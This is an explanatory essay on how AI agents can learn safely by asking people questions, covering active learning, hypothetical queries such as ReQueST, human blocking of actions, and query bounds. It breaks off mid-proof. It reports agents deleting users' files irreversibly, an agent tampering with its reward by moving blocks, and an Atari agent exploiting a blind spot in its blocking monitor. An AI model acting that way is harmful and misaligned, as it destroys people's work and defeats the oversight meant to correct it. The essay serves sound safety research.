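# Dangerous questions and dangerous actions when an AI learns by asking people

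## Learning by asking a human teacher

An AI system can learn what people want, and what would harm them, by training on examples someone prepared beforehand, by acting and observing what happens, or by asking a person. In active learning, the system chooses which questions to ask. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) explains that a learner that picks its own examples should need fewer of them. This matters because answering takes people's time. Marking up a single minute of recorded speech sound by sound, for instance, can take nearly seven hours.

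The teacher is the person who answers, and a query is one question put to the teacher. Researchers also call the teacher an oracle, annotator, mentor or user. The word "oracle" wrongly suggests someone who is always right and never tires. Settles already listed oracles whose answers change with fatigue as one of the field's open problems. In *From Selection to Generation*, a survey of active learning with language models, Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) add that human annotators differ in expertise, have cognitive biases and disagree with one another.

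Xia and colleagues describe active learning as a loop. The learner selects an example that looks informative, either because the current model is unsure how to label it or because it differs from the examples it already has. The teacher labels it, the model trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until new labels stop improving the model or the query budget runs out. The query budget is the number of questions the learner may ask, or the amount of the teacher's attention it may use. In the simplest version of the problem, the learner aims for the best possible model within that budget, so every question counts as one unit, regardless of its content or who has to read it.

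Most of this work assumes the learner can choose from a large pool of examples. An agent working on someone's computer is closer to what Settles calls stream-based sampling, where cases arrive one at a time and the learner must decide immediately whether to ask about each. A learner can also invent its own queries, though *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) warns that people may not understand them.

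### Kinds of query

The oldest kind of query is the label query, in which the AI asks the teacher to categorize something, for example to say whether an email is spam. In a comparison query, the AI shows the teacher two or more outputs and asks which is best. In a demonstration query, the AI asks the teacher to show it what to do. A doctor supervising a surgical robot answers a demonstration query by taking over at a difficult moment.

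A clarifying question is meant to settle what the person wants before the system acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, a user says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that doesn't ask what this means deletes all the files. An approval query asks permission for a particular act. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes how Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can by default read files in its working directory without asking but must get a person's approval before it changes code or systems. Users can also grant standing permission for routine tasks.

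An AI usually learns something it can use again when a person's answer is a label, a comparison or a demonstration. A clarification may matter for only one task, and an approval may just let the action go ahead without teaching the AI anything.

### Why trial and error fails

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. This requires exploration, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines as taking actions that look less than ideal given current information but help the learner understand its surroundings. Some common methods pick actions at random, while others treat untried actions as promising. Exploring like this in a video game can at worst lose points or a life, but it can make a robot helicopter fly into the ground.

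Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from UC Berkeley, reduces the difficulty to a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell". A learner must choose between two actions, one leading to Heaven, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to Hell, which gives 0 forever. Nothing the learner can observe beforehand tells them apart. Suppose it picks the left-hand action with probability *p*. It then ends up in Hell with probability *p* if Hell is on the left, and 1 − *p* if Hell is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so no rule for choosing can guarantee better odds than a coin toss. More experience does not help, because the learner can never leave either state. Even after a million steps, its expected loss in the worse case is at least half of the available reward. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees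 avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error and can therefore safely try everything.

Plaut calls errors "irreparable" rather than "irreversible" because people can make up for some errors that they cannot undo. For example, nobody can unbreak a mug, but its owner can buy another. A catastrophe is harm that nobody can repair, so it must not happen even once.

Amodei and colleagues say that designers can simply forbid the bad actions in the case of a helicopter, whose programmers can make it climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works less well for a system that runs a power grid, which can fail in too many ways to list. Broader training helps only up to a point. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase there. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, and more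 computation on the same data won't settle which, so someone has to tell the robot.

Asking a person therefore looks like the remedy. Amodei and colleagues note that someone can learn about tigers by buying a tiger or by buying a book about tigers, and that it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Asking a teacher is like buying the book. The owner of the vase already knows what it is worth, so the robot can find out without breaking it. Plaut proposes agents that ask for help when they recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, and act cautiously until help arrives.

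In 2016, Amodei and colleagues identified two difficulties with this. A learner may take too many risky actions, or take them too fast, for a person to check. It must also judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, which is part of what it has yet to learn. Plaut concedes that asking stops working when there are too many agents for each supervisor, but replies that, at least where the stakes are high, nobody should deploy agents that people cannot at least partly supervise. That is reasonable, but both Plaut and Amodei's group are discussing whether help will be available, and they assume that asking for it does no damage.

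### The backup files

A laptop's disk is nearly full, and its owner has told an agent to tidy it. The agent is a program that uses a language model and can run commands on the laptop. It finds a large folder of backup files that nobody has opened for three years. Most of the files duplicate documents stored elsewhere on the laptop, but some photographs have no match there. These may be the only copies, or there may be others on a drive in a cupboard. The agent can delete the folder, leave it alone, or ask the owner.

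Deleting the folder completes the AI's task if the photographs were spare copies, but loses them permanently if they were the only ones. Tom's Hardware has reported similar mistakes. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. In *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted months of work.

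Leaving the folder alone is usually safe, but the disk stays full and the owner has to do the job. If that night's scheduled backup then fails for lack of space and the laptop breaks the next day, the owner loses the newest files instead of the oldest because the agent was cautious.

The remaining option is to ask the owner, who may know the answer and give it in five seconds. But the owner may remember the documents, forget the photographs and approve the deletion. If the agent asks "Remove redundant backups?", it implies that the files are redundant, which is what it needed to find out. The message may also expose file names to a client if it appears while the owner is sharing the screen. Or it may be the thirtieth message of the day, and the owner may have stopped reading them at around the tenth.

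An agent can sometimes avoid the choice by taking an action that can be undone. When a user asks to clear out old promotional emails, OpenAI would have the assistant offer to archive them instead of deleting them, so that the user can get them back. The agent on the laptop could likewise move the folder to other storage, if the owner has any. Making mistakes repairable is very useful, but it may well require a question too.

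### Dangerous actions and dangerous questions

A dangerous action is one that may cause serious harm if the system carries it out. A dangerous question is one that may cause harm when asked or answered, even if nobody takes the action it describes. The test for telling them apart is whether any harm would remain if the action never happened. This test is harder to apply in four cases.

A question about a terrible act can be harmless. For example, an agent might ask a hospital's IT manager whether it may ever erase all the patient records to free disk space. Erasing them would be a catastrophe, but the question only takes a few seconds of the manager's time and perhaps causes some alarm, and the answer is valuable. Asking about imagined behaviour is attractive because a system that avoided every question about terrible acts would have no safe way to learn that they are terrible.

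A question can also be dangerous when the action it asks about is harmless. Suppose the agent on the laptop is about to move a folder of medical letters from one drive to another, and asks a colleague who shares the machine whether it can move "Oncology appointments". Moving the folder harms nobody, but the question discloses an illness. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a website, rather than a colleague, receives the private information. A user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and a web page recommends checking at an address that contains the user's social security number. Checking eligibility is harmless, but just opening the address could expose the number.

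Other questions, such as "May I delete this temporary file?", are harmless when asked once but harmful when asked a hundred times. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything, a form of approval fatigue. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, instructs the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous but counts needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. A safeguard that inspects questions one by one will miss this danger, because each question is harmless on its own.

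The distinction is least clear for approval requests. If an agent asks "Delete 4,212 files?" and the owner clicks yes, the files are deleted. Under the test above, the danger belongs to the action, because clicking no changes nothing. But the click triggers the deletion directly, whereas after an ordinary answer the agent can still compare what the teacher said with other evidence before it acts. It makes more sense to treat an approval request as part of the action it authorizes, and to judge it by how likely a mistaken yes is and how much that yes would destroy. Standing permission makes the problem worse, because one click then covers actions that nobody has yet described.

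### Where the harm comes from

A question can do harm in four ways. It takes the teacher's time and attention, leaving less for later questions and the teacher's own work. It can give the teacher a false picture if its wording or the learner's selection of cases is slanted. Its content can hurt the teacher or somebody else who sees it, for example by revealing a private fact or by spreading true information that helps people do damage (an information hazard). Finally, the teacher can answer it wrongly, so that the learner applies a false rule to cases nobody asked about.

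That last kind of harm can happen even if the action in the question is never taken. For example, an owner who is thinking of one folder may say that old backups are junk, then keep that folder but lose a different one next month.

### What an answer is worth

If asking has drawbacks, a learner needs to estimate what it gains by asking. This gain, called the value of information, is how much better the learner's decisions are likely to be after it hears the answer. To estimate it, the learner first works out how well its best choice without asking would turn out on average. It then finds the best choice given each possible answer and averages how well those choices would turn out, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of information is the second average minus the first. Expressed as a number, it becomes part of a rule for choosing whether to act, ask or hold back.

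The same question can be worth very little or a great deal, depending on what the agent would have done without asking. In the case of the backup files, suppose the agent would leave the folder alone if it could not ask. Asking then helps only if the owner says that there are other copies of the photographs, because the agent can delete the folder and free some disk space. If the agent would otherwise have deleted the folder, asking saves the photographs when the owner says that they are the only copies.

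It also follows that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. The agent may not know which program created the folder, but if no answer would change what it does next, it has no reason to interrupt anyone.

Settles suggests that a learner might stop asking once new answers cost more than the current model's errors. This comparison is awkward because it requires a common unit. One method Settles describes, using voicemail messages as the example, prices the teacher's time at one cent per second and each misclassified message at ten dollars. Those prices are debatable, but it is much harder to put any price on losing the only photographs of a dead parent.

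The estimate also depends on how good the teacher's answers are. An owner who clicks yes to everything will do so whether or not the photographs exist elsewhere, so the agent learns nothing from the click about whether there are other copies. If the agent would otherwise have left the folder alone but deletes it because of that click, it would have done better not to ask.

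## Asking about dangerous actions without taking them

The question about erasing a hospital's patient records is a hypothetical query, meaning one about an action or situation that someone has described or simulated but that has not happened. Such queries let the learner find out that an action is catastrophic before anyone takes it, if the learner can describe the harmful situation without causing it, the teacher can judge the description correctly, and the judgment carries over to the real world.

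Any of them can fail on the laptop with the backup files. An agent that has overlooked the photographs cannot ask about losing them. If it notices them but lists them in its question under names like IMG_2041, the owner may not know which pictures it means. And the right answer for one folder may be wrong for another.

### If questions were free

Learning with catastrophes, a theoretical model from 2016, assumes that describing and judging possible behavior takes no effort. An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, a teacher can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, even if the episode never took place, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. Once the agent acts for real, it can no longer ask, because nobody has time to review each action,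 and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

The teacher should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could fairly expect it to cope with them. If the laptop's disk fails on its own and the photographs are lost, the agent made no bad decision. If the agent deletes the photographs because a perfect imitation of its owner has asked it to every day for a year, its observations are too far-fetched for people to fairly expect it to cope with them.

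With unlimited questions, a simple procedure would make any competent learning algorithm safe. Before each episode, the designers run the agent in every possible environment. If any run ends in catastrophe, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent and search again. They let the agent act in the real world only when the search finds no catastrophes. The retraining must eventually end, because the number of catastrophic transcripts needed is at most the time the algorithm would take to learn the best catastrophe-free policy (rule for choosing actions), plus the number of episodes.

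The search is slow because there are so many possible futures to check. If the agent can observe any of ten things at each step, then twenty steps can unfold in 10<sup>20</sup> ways, and a camera can show far more than ten things. A faster version uses a second AI system, which acts as the environment and earns a reward whenever it leads the agent into a catastrophe. The agent may act once this adversary has failed a fixed number of times in a row. But this version loses the guarantee, because the adversary may miss a catastrophe that is possible.

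The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, which may be impossible, depending on what the teacher sees. Suppose the teacher judges only by what the agent observed, and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate. Then for any observation the teacher would call catastrophic, some environment produces it no matter how the agent behaves, so no policy is safe. To avoid this, the designers must either restrict which environments count or let the teacher judge the agent's actions as well as the outcome. The two conditions above do some of each, but they make the teacher's job harder. An empty photo folder looks the same whether the agent deleted its contents or the disk failed, so the teacher has to know what the agent did and what it could have foreseen. A sufficiently capable system might also do something catastrophic that looks harmless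 to a person, who would then need help from other AI systems to judge it.

### How ReQueST finds its questions

In earlier methods, people judged what an agent had already done, so the agent had to reach an unsafe state before anyone could tell it that the state was unsafe (Leike and Reddy, 2019, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*). *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), an algorithm that looks for the most useful hypothetical queries instead of trying all of them.

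ReQueST starts with a model of the environment, a program that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. The researchers trained this model mostly on recordings of agents acting at random. The model can generate an imagined trajectory τ, a sequence of situations and actions, and estimate the probability *p*(τ) that it would occur.

ReQueST then uses this model to compose four kinds of imagined behaviour for the teacher to judge:

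- Behaviour the learner is unsure about. Several neural networks predict the teacher's labels, and ReQueST looks for trajectories on which they disagree.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward. This exposes reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by doing something that the teacher does not want.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which gives the teacher more unsafe examples to label.
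- Behaviour that differs as much as possible from what the teacher has already seen.

These are substitutes for the value of information, which Reddy and colleagues could not calculate directly. For each kind, ReQueST searches for the trajectory that maximises

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

Here *J*(τ) measures how well the trajectory fits the purpose, for instance how much the networks disagree about it. The second term penalizes unrealistic trajectories, and the designers choose its weight, λ. Suppose one trajectory has a *J* of 10 but a probability of one in a million, while another has a *J* of 4 and a probability of one in a hundred. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are about −13.8 and −4.6. With λ at 1, the totals are −3.8 and −0.6, so ReQueST picks the more realistic trajectory. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 8.6 and 3.5, so it picks the less realistic one.

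The teacher labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and each label stands for a fixed reward. The networks train on the new labels and ReQueST composes another batch. The teacher can stop when the behaviour that the networks rate best really is good, the behaviour they rate worst really is bad, and the cases where their predictions are uncertain are ones that the teacher also finds ambiguous. Finally, the researchers deploy an agent that plans ahead. It simulates courses of action in the environment model, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and begins the one with the highest total.

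### The navigation experiment

ReQueST's most striking result comes from a small navigation task, in which an agent moves around a square with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. During training the agent starts in the lower left corner, near the goal, but in the test it starts in the opposite corner and has to get around the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that asked only about places the agent had been. Those methods learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. However, a chart by Leike and Reddy shows that the rate at which its agent reached the goal fluctuated between about 60% and 80%.

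Imagined behaviour also let the teacher correct a mistake before the learner acted on it. The learner had seen good states only above and to the right of its starting point, so it predicted that states further in that direction would be even better. ReQueST's reward-maximising queries therefore showed states in the far corner. The teacher labelled them neutral, and the learner changed its prediction.

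However, the experiment tests only part of the argument. The teacher was a simulated user, a program that looked up the true label each time. The researchers also wrote the environment model for this task by hand, and each query placed the agent somewhere on the map. So the learner could easily describe the trap, and the teacher could not misjudge it. The result does support the last premise, that labels for imagined places can guide an agent through places it has never visited. But ReQueST's advantage depended on the change of starting corner. When the agents started where they had trained, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

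### Realistic questions and informative ones

The best value of λ varied widely between tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tried handwritten digit recognition, training the learner on the digits 5 to 9 and testing it on 0 to 4, and an intermediate λ worked best. In the navigation task, where they tried only the two extremes, the agent needed a λ of zero, which puts no penalty on unrealistic queries. In Car Racing, a video game in which a car should stay on the road, the best λ was effectively infinite, so every imagined frame had to follow from the environment model.

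They attribute the difference to how far the test departs from the training. An agent that will face unfamiliar situations has to ask about them, even if the questions look odd. Car Racing used the same starting conditions throughout, so odd questions were less useful there, and a person would have struggled to interpret them. Even with a high λ, ReQueST's imagined drives were incomprehensible until the researchers made each one begin from a real frame. Realistic questions could still be about bad driving. Of the four kinds of query, the most important in Car Racing was the one that minimised predicted reward, which showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could.

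People can give unreliable answers to questions that are informative but unrealistic, as an experiment from 1992 shows. Baum and Lang wanted a program to learn to tell handwritten digits apart, such as a 5 and a 7. Their algorithm took one image of each and searched for the boundary along the line between them, starting by asking a person to label the halfway image. If the answer was 5, the boundary had to lie nearer the 7, so the algorithm next asked about the image halfway along the remaining stretch. Ten correct answers would locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line. But the images in the middle were blurs that resembled neither digit, and people labelled them very inconsistently, according to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997).

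*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) quotes the original paper, which describes a slightly different procedure. Baum and Lang expected people to make errors if they had to type a label for each image, so they let participants scan through the images with a mouse and click on one at the edge of recognisability. This did not help much. Three algorithms that learned from ordinary labelled digits did better, as did a method that put the boundary midway between the two starting images without asking anyone.

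Many researchers concluded that invented queries do not work in practice. Bary disagrees and argues that finding the exact boundary between two digits is an unnatural task, and that other questions would have suited people better. That is fair, but the algorithm made the task unnatural, because an algorithm that looks for a boundary learns most from cases close to it, which are also the cases people find hardest. ReQueST's queries about uncertain behaviour also clustered around the edges of the goal and the trap.

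Angluin and colleagues suggest letting the teacher say "I don't know". In one version of their model, the learner can then give those cases any label, which is fine for an image like a blur between a 5 and a 7, where the label doesn't matter. It would be a bad rule for dangerous actions, where a teacher's uncertainty is a reason to hold back. Bary instead studies keeping queries close to real examples, for instance by changing one word in a sentence the learner has already seen. The questions should then make sense, and Bary proves that for some problems the learner can still learn more from them than from examples alone. But a learner that can make only small changes to what it has seen will not discover dangers in situations very different from those examples.

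### People judging imagined video

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent sees a computer-generated arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the agent must not touch two red blocks. The distance between the blocks sets the agent's reward, so moving them amounts to tampering with that reward.

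To train the environment model, twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena. They were told to go everywhere and try everything, but not to fall off or touch the blocks. Judging the imagined behaviour took only ten more hours. Contractors watched short clips generated by the model and drew a curve over each one that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom as soon as the agent came too close to an edge or a block. They did this for 500 clips of random behaviour, then for 200 clips that ReQueST had optimised to have very high or very low predicted reward.

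In the arena without walls, an agent that learned by trial and error ate all three apples, but only after falling more than 900 times, even in the best case. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors who slipped while exploring. In the version with the blocks, the trial-and-error agent pushed them apart to keep its reward permanently high and barely did the task, which only the ReQueST agent could do.

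This is much better evidence than the navigation task, because people were judging the output of a learned model. But the clips were often blurry. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to draw a 0 if they could not tell what was happening, but they also drew a 0 when the agent was looking at a bare wall, so the learner received the same label in both cases. With apples this only makes the agent less effective, but a blur could also hide a fall. Sharper video would help, although realistic clips of someone getting hurt might distress the people who watch them. Even the apple clips gave contractors mild motion sickness in one round, because the interface lagged.

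It also helped that danger came on gradually in the experiment, so the teacher could mark an agent's approach to the edge as bad before it fell. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe turns into unsafe almost instantly. Deleting files is closer to the cup example because there is little warning before the harm is done.

Rahtz's team also tried simpler labels, in which contractors marked moments as good, unsafe or neutral instead of drawing a curve. The resulting agent could barely eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so it had almost no examples of success to learn from. The same could easily happen with a rare hazard, since people cannot warn a learner about something that never appears in its questions.

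### Letting the teacher invent the accidents

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, criticise ReQueST for keeping the teacher involved for a long time while a computer repeatedly works out new batches of questions. In their method, DROPJ, a person plays inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and can crash as often as they like. The person then compares pairs of clips from these sessions, picks the better clip in each pair and says whether safety was the reason.

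The reason changes what the learner takes from the answer. A reward model gives the two clips total scores *A* and *B*, and predicts that the teacher will prefer the first with probability

*e*<sup>*A*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*A*</sup> + *e*<sup>*B*</sup>)

For an ordinary preference, training might aim for a probability of 0.75, which the model reaches when *A* is about 1.1 higher than *B*. If the teacher rejected the other clip as unsafe, the target is 1. No finite gap reaches 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, and unsafe behaviour ends up with a much lower score than behaviour that is merely worse.

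In tests with real users on Car Racing and a harder version with potholes and other cars, generating clips this way took far less computing time than the alternatives and sometimes led to better driving. Giving safety reasons could make the deployed agent significantly safer, though it sometimes made the agent perform worse or made it less safe in another way. A person who has just steered a car into a pothole should also recognise the clip easily. But players will mostly try the accidents they can think of, while ReQueST's search can find behaviour that nobody had in mind.

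### Where the simulator comes from

The learner needs some experience of the world before it can simulate actions, and getting that experience may be dangerous. ReQueST's environment model learned from random actions, which could lead to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that the same model can be used for any number of later tasks, so the risk per task becomes small. This argument holds for minor damage, such as dents and scratches, but not for catastrophes, however many tasks benefit. Their other suggestion, to train the model on safe demonstrations by experts and on records of past failures, is more promising.

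Rahtz and colleagues checked whether safe demonstrations are enough. They threw out every recording in which a contractor had fallen off or touched a block, retrained the environment model, and had contractors judge a new set of clips. The final agent's safety did not change significantly. So people can teach a learner to stay away from a cliff even if its model was trained without any examples of falls. The researchers still needed 160 hours of exploration by people who could move around safely, and they doubt that every task allows this. For example, few people can fly a helicopter well enough to explore safely.

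*SafeDojo* (2026) gets its examples of accidents from a conventional simulator instead. It trains a robot arm inside a model that generates video of what the arm's movements would do. For each group of tasks, this model learned from 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which included collisions, while the real robot contributed only collision-free demonstrations. A small neural network, rather than a person, assesses the imagined movements by estimating the probability that the arm will hit an obstacle at each step, and training penalises movements that look risky.

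When obstacles were close to the target object, this raised the share of tasks that the arm completed without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the best rival method. When the obstacles were in positions it had not trained on, the method did only about as well as the best method without an environment model. A neural network can evaluate far more imagined movements than a person could. This works because a simulator can detect exactly when two objects touch, but a simulator can't identify which box of old papers the owner would hate to lose.

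### Blocking real actions

The alternative is to let the agent attempt real actions and have a person stop the dangerous ones. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues did this with agents learning three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

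Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose outcomes to count as catastrophes. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own barriers. Neither agent ever caused its catastrophe. In Road Runner, any death on the first level counted, and intervention cut the rate from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. An early version of the Blocker did much worse. After 16 million frames, the agent learned that it could earn extra points by waiting in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it, a position that the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous.

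Blocking avoids some of the problems with hypothetical queries. It needs no environment model, and the person sees the actual situation instead of a blurry or incomplete description. But they must notice the danger and react in time. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says this can be difficult even for safety drivers in self-driving cars.

It also becomes more expensive as the agent gets safer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

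*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

where *t* is the time needed to judge one observation, *N* is the number of catastrophic attempts that the Blocker has to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic attempt. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. With an agent that careful from the start, someone would have had to watch for 110 days to teach the same simple rule.

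With hypothetical queries, the learner doesn't have to wait for a dangerous attempt. If half of its questions were about catastrophes, ρ would be 2, and the teacher could judge 120 catastrophes in just over three minutes at the same speed. This estimate is too optimistic, because imagined scenes may take longer to judge and may teach less. At the pace of Rahtz's contractors, who needed about 90 seconds per clip, the judging would take six hours, which is still much less than 110 days.

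It would make sense to combine hypothetical queries with human oversight. Saunders says in the interview that it would be better to train the Blocker before the agent starts learning, and hypothetical queries are one way to do that. A person could then watch for dangers that nobody had imagined. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), which uses real robots, a second AI agent learns when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control, but a human can still take over.

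## How many questions safe learning needs

The 2016 model of learning with catastrophes did not penalize questions, and Rahtz's team could hire contractors to answer theirs. An agent that works for years with one busy owner must limit its questions. Theorists usually compare the number of queries with *T*, the number of steps the agent takes. The number is sublinear if it grows more slowly than *T*, so that the agent asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions. An agent that asks √*T* questions asks 100 in 10,000 steps, or one per 100 steps, but 1,000 in a million steps, or one per 1,000. An agent that asks at every tenth step never becomes more independent.

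### Answering correctly or admitting ignorance

The strictest standard forbids wrong answers. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is correct. An imagined adversary picks a series of inputs to make the problem as hard as possible. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know" and be told the correct one. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a limit the designers choose in advance. The framework, KWIK for short, also requires a limit on the number of queries, meaning the number of times the learner says "I don't know".

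If there are finitely many hypotheses and the teacher makes no errors, the learner can answer when all the remaining hypotheses agree and ask when they don't. Each reply rules out at least one hypothesis, so with n hypotheses the learner asks at most n − 1 questions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular always starts a fight unless another, the peacemaker, is there. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 questions before it can predict every evening correctly. If it instead memorised the outcome for each possible group of regulars, it might need 1,024.

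Other problems need far more questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers a case in which only one of 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs is positive, and the learner may have to see all but one of them before it is sure which. For example, if a machine has 20 switches and only one combination of settings is harmful, the learner might need 1,048,575 questions to find it. A learner allowed to make mistakes could call every combination harmless and be wrong only once, which would be fine for a spam filter but not if the one mistake is a catastrophe. Forbidding mistakes can therefore exponentially increase the number of questions a learner needs.

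### Noticing ambiguity in the training data

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposes that AI systems should detect when their training data leave the right answer open, and ask a person only then. It illustrates the problem with a well-known parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well. Researchers found that all the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise bright pictures. A better system would have detected that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds, and asked for clarification.

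A KWIK learner could do this if one of its hypotheses was about tanks and another about brightness. The two would disagree about an American tank in sunshine, and a single label would show which was right. But Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantee fails if the correct hypothesis is missing. The remaining hypotheses may then agree on a wrong answer, which the learner gives without warning. One variant of KWIK handles some of these cases, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple linear rules. A more basic problem with ordinary neural networks is that they tend to be overconfident about a single explanation, so they don't detect when they need to ask.

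### When every case is a borderline case

Even a very simple rule can require endless questions if the cases arrive in an unlucky order. Suppose that files above a certain age are safe to delete, but the agent doesn't know that age. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes an adversary who first presents a file in the middle of the possible range, then one in the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. For each file, the agent must either take a penalty for asking or guess with even odds, so its losses grow in proportion to the number of steps. Baum and Lang's algorithm used the same halving search to find a boundary quickly, but here the search works against the learner, because it never gets a case that earlier answers have already settled.

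Real files rarely arrive in the worst possible order. In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) studies a learner that receives some inputs at random from a fixed source and others from an adversary. The learner may decline to answer the adversary's inputs without penalty, but nobody tells it which they are. For some simple classes of rules, every algorithm must either make on the order of √*T* mistakes in *T* steps or decline that many ordinary inputs, which would be about 1,000 in a million steps. Montasser gives the first general guarantees for the harder case in which no rule in the class is entirely correct. With one setting, the algorithm needlessly declines around *T*<sup>2/3</sup> inputs at most, and makes at most around that many more mistakes than the best rule. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 of each in a million steps. This is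 1% of the steps, but 10,000 extra mistakes are not negligible when a mistake can be catastrophic.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the possibility of catastrophe into the objective. At each step *t*, the agent sees an input *x<sub>t</sub>* and either chooses an action *y<sub>t</sub>* or asks the teacher. Its payoff μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *y<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, assuming that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through the whole run is the product

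μ<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) × μ<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>) × … × μ<sub>*T*</sub>(*x<sub>T</sub>*, *y<sub>T</sub>*)

Most theories of learning instead add up payoffs and count a learner as successful if its average loss per step goes to zero. This standard is much too lenient when a mistake can be catastrophic. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

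The agent's regret is the teacher's probability of getting through the run minus the agent's. If these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as *T* grows, while the number of queries grows more slowly than *T*.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the teacher, who shows what they would do with the current input. The agent then receives the payoff of that action.

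For the answer to be of any use later, it must apply to more than one input. Plaut's group therefore assume local generalisation, which means that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let π(*x*) be the teacher's action for input *x*. Then for any other input *x′*,

|μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*)

The constant *L* limits how quickly advice can become less safe as it is applied to more distant inputs. If *L* is 1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, using one input's advice on the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

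### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries has worst-case expected regret approaching 1. This means that in some situations the teacher is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

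The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and which one is safe is set independently for each section. The dangerous action is worst in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges. The payoffs therefore change gradually, as local generalisation requires, but the AI learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one.

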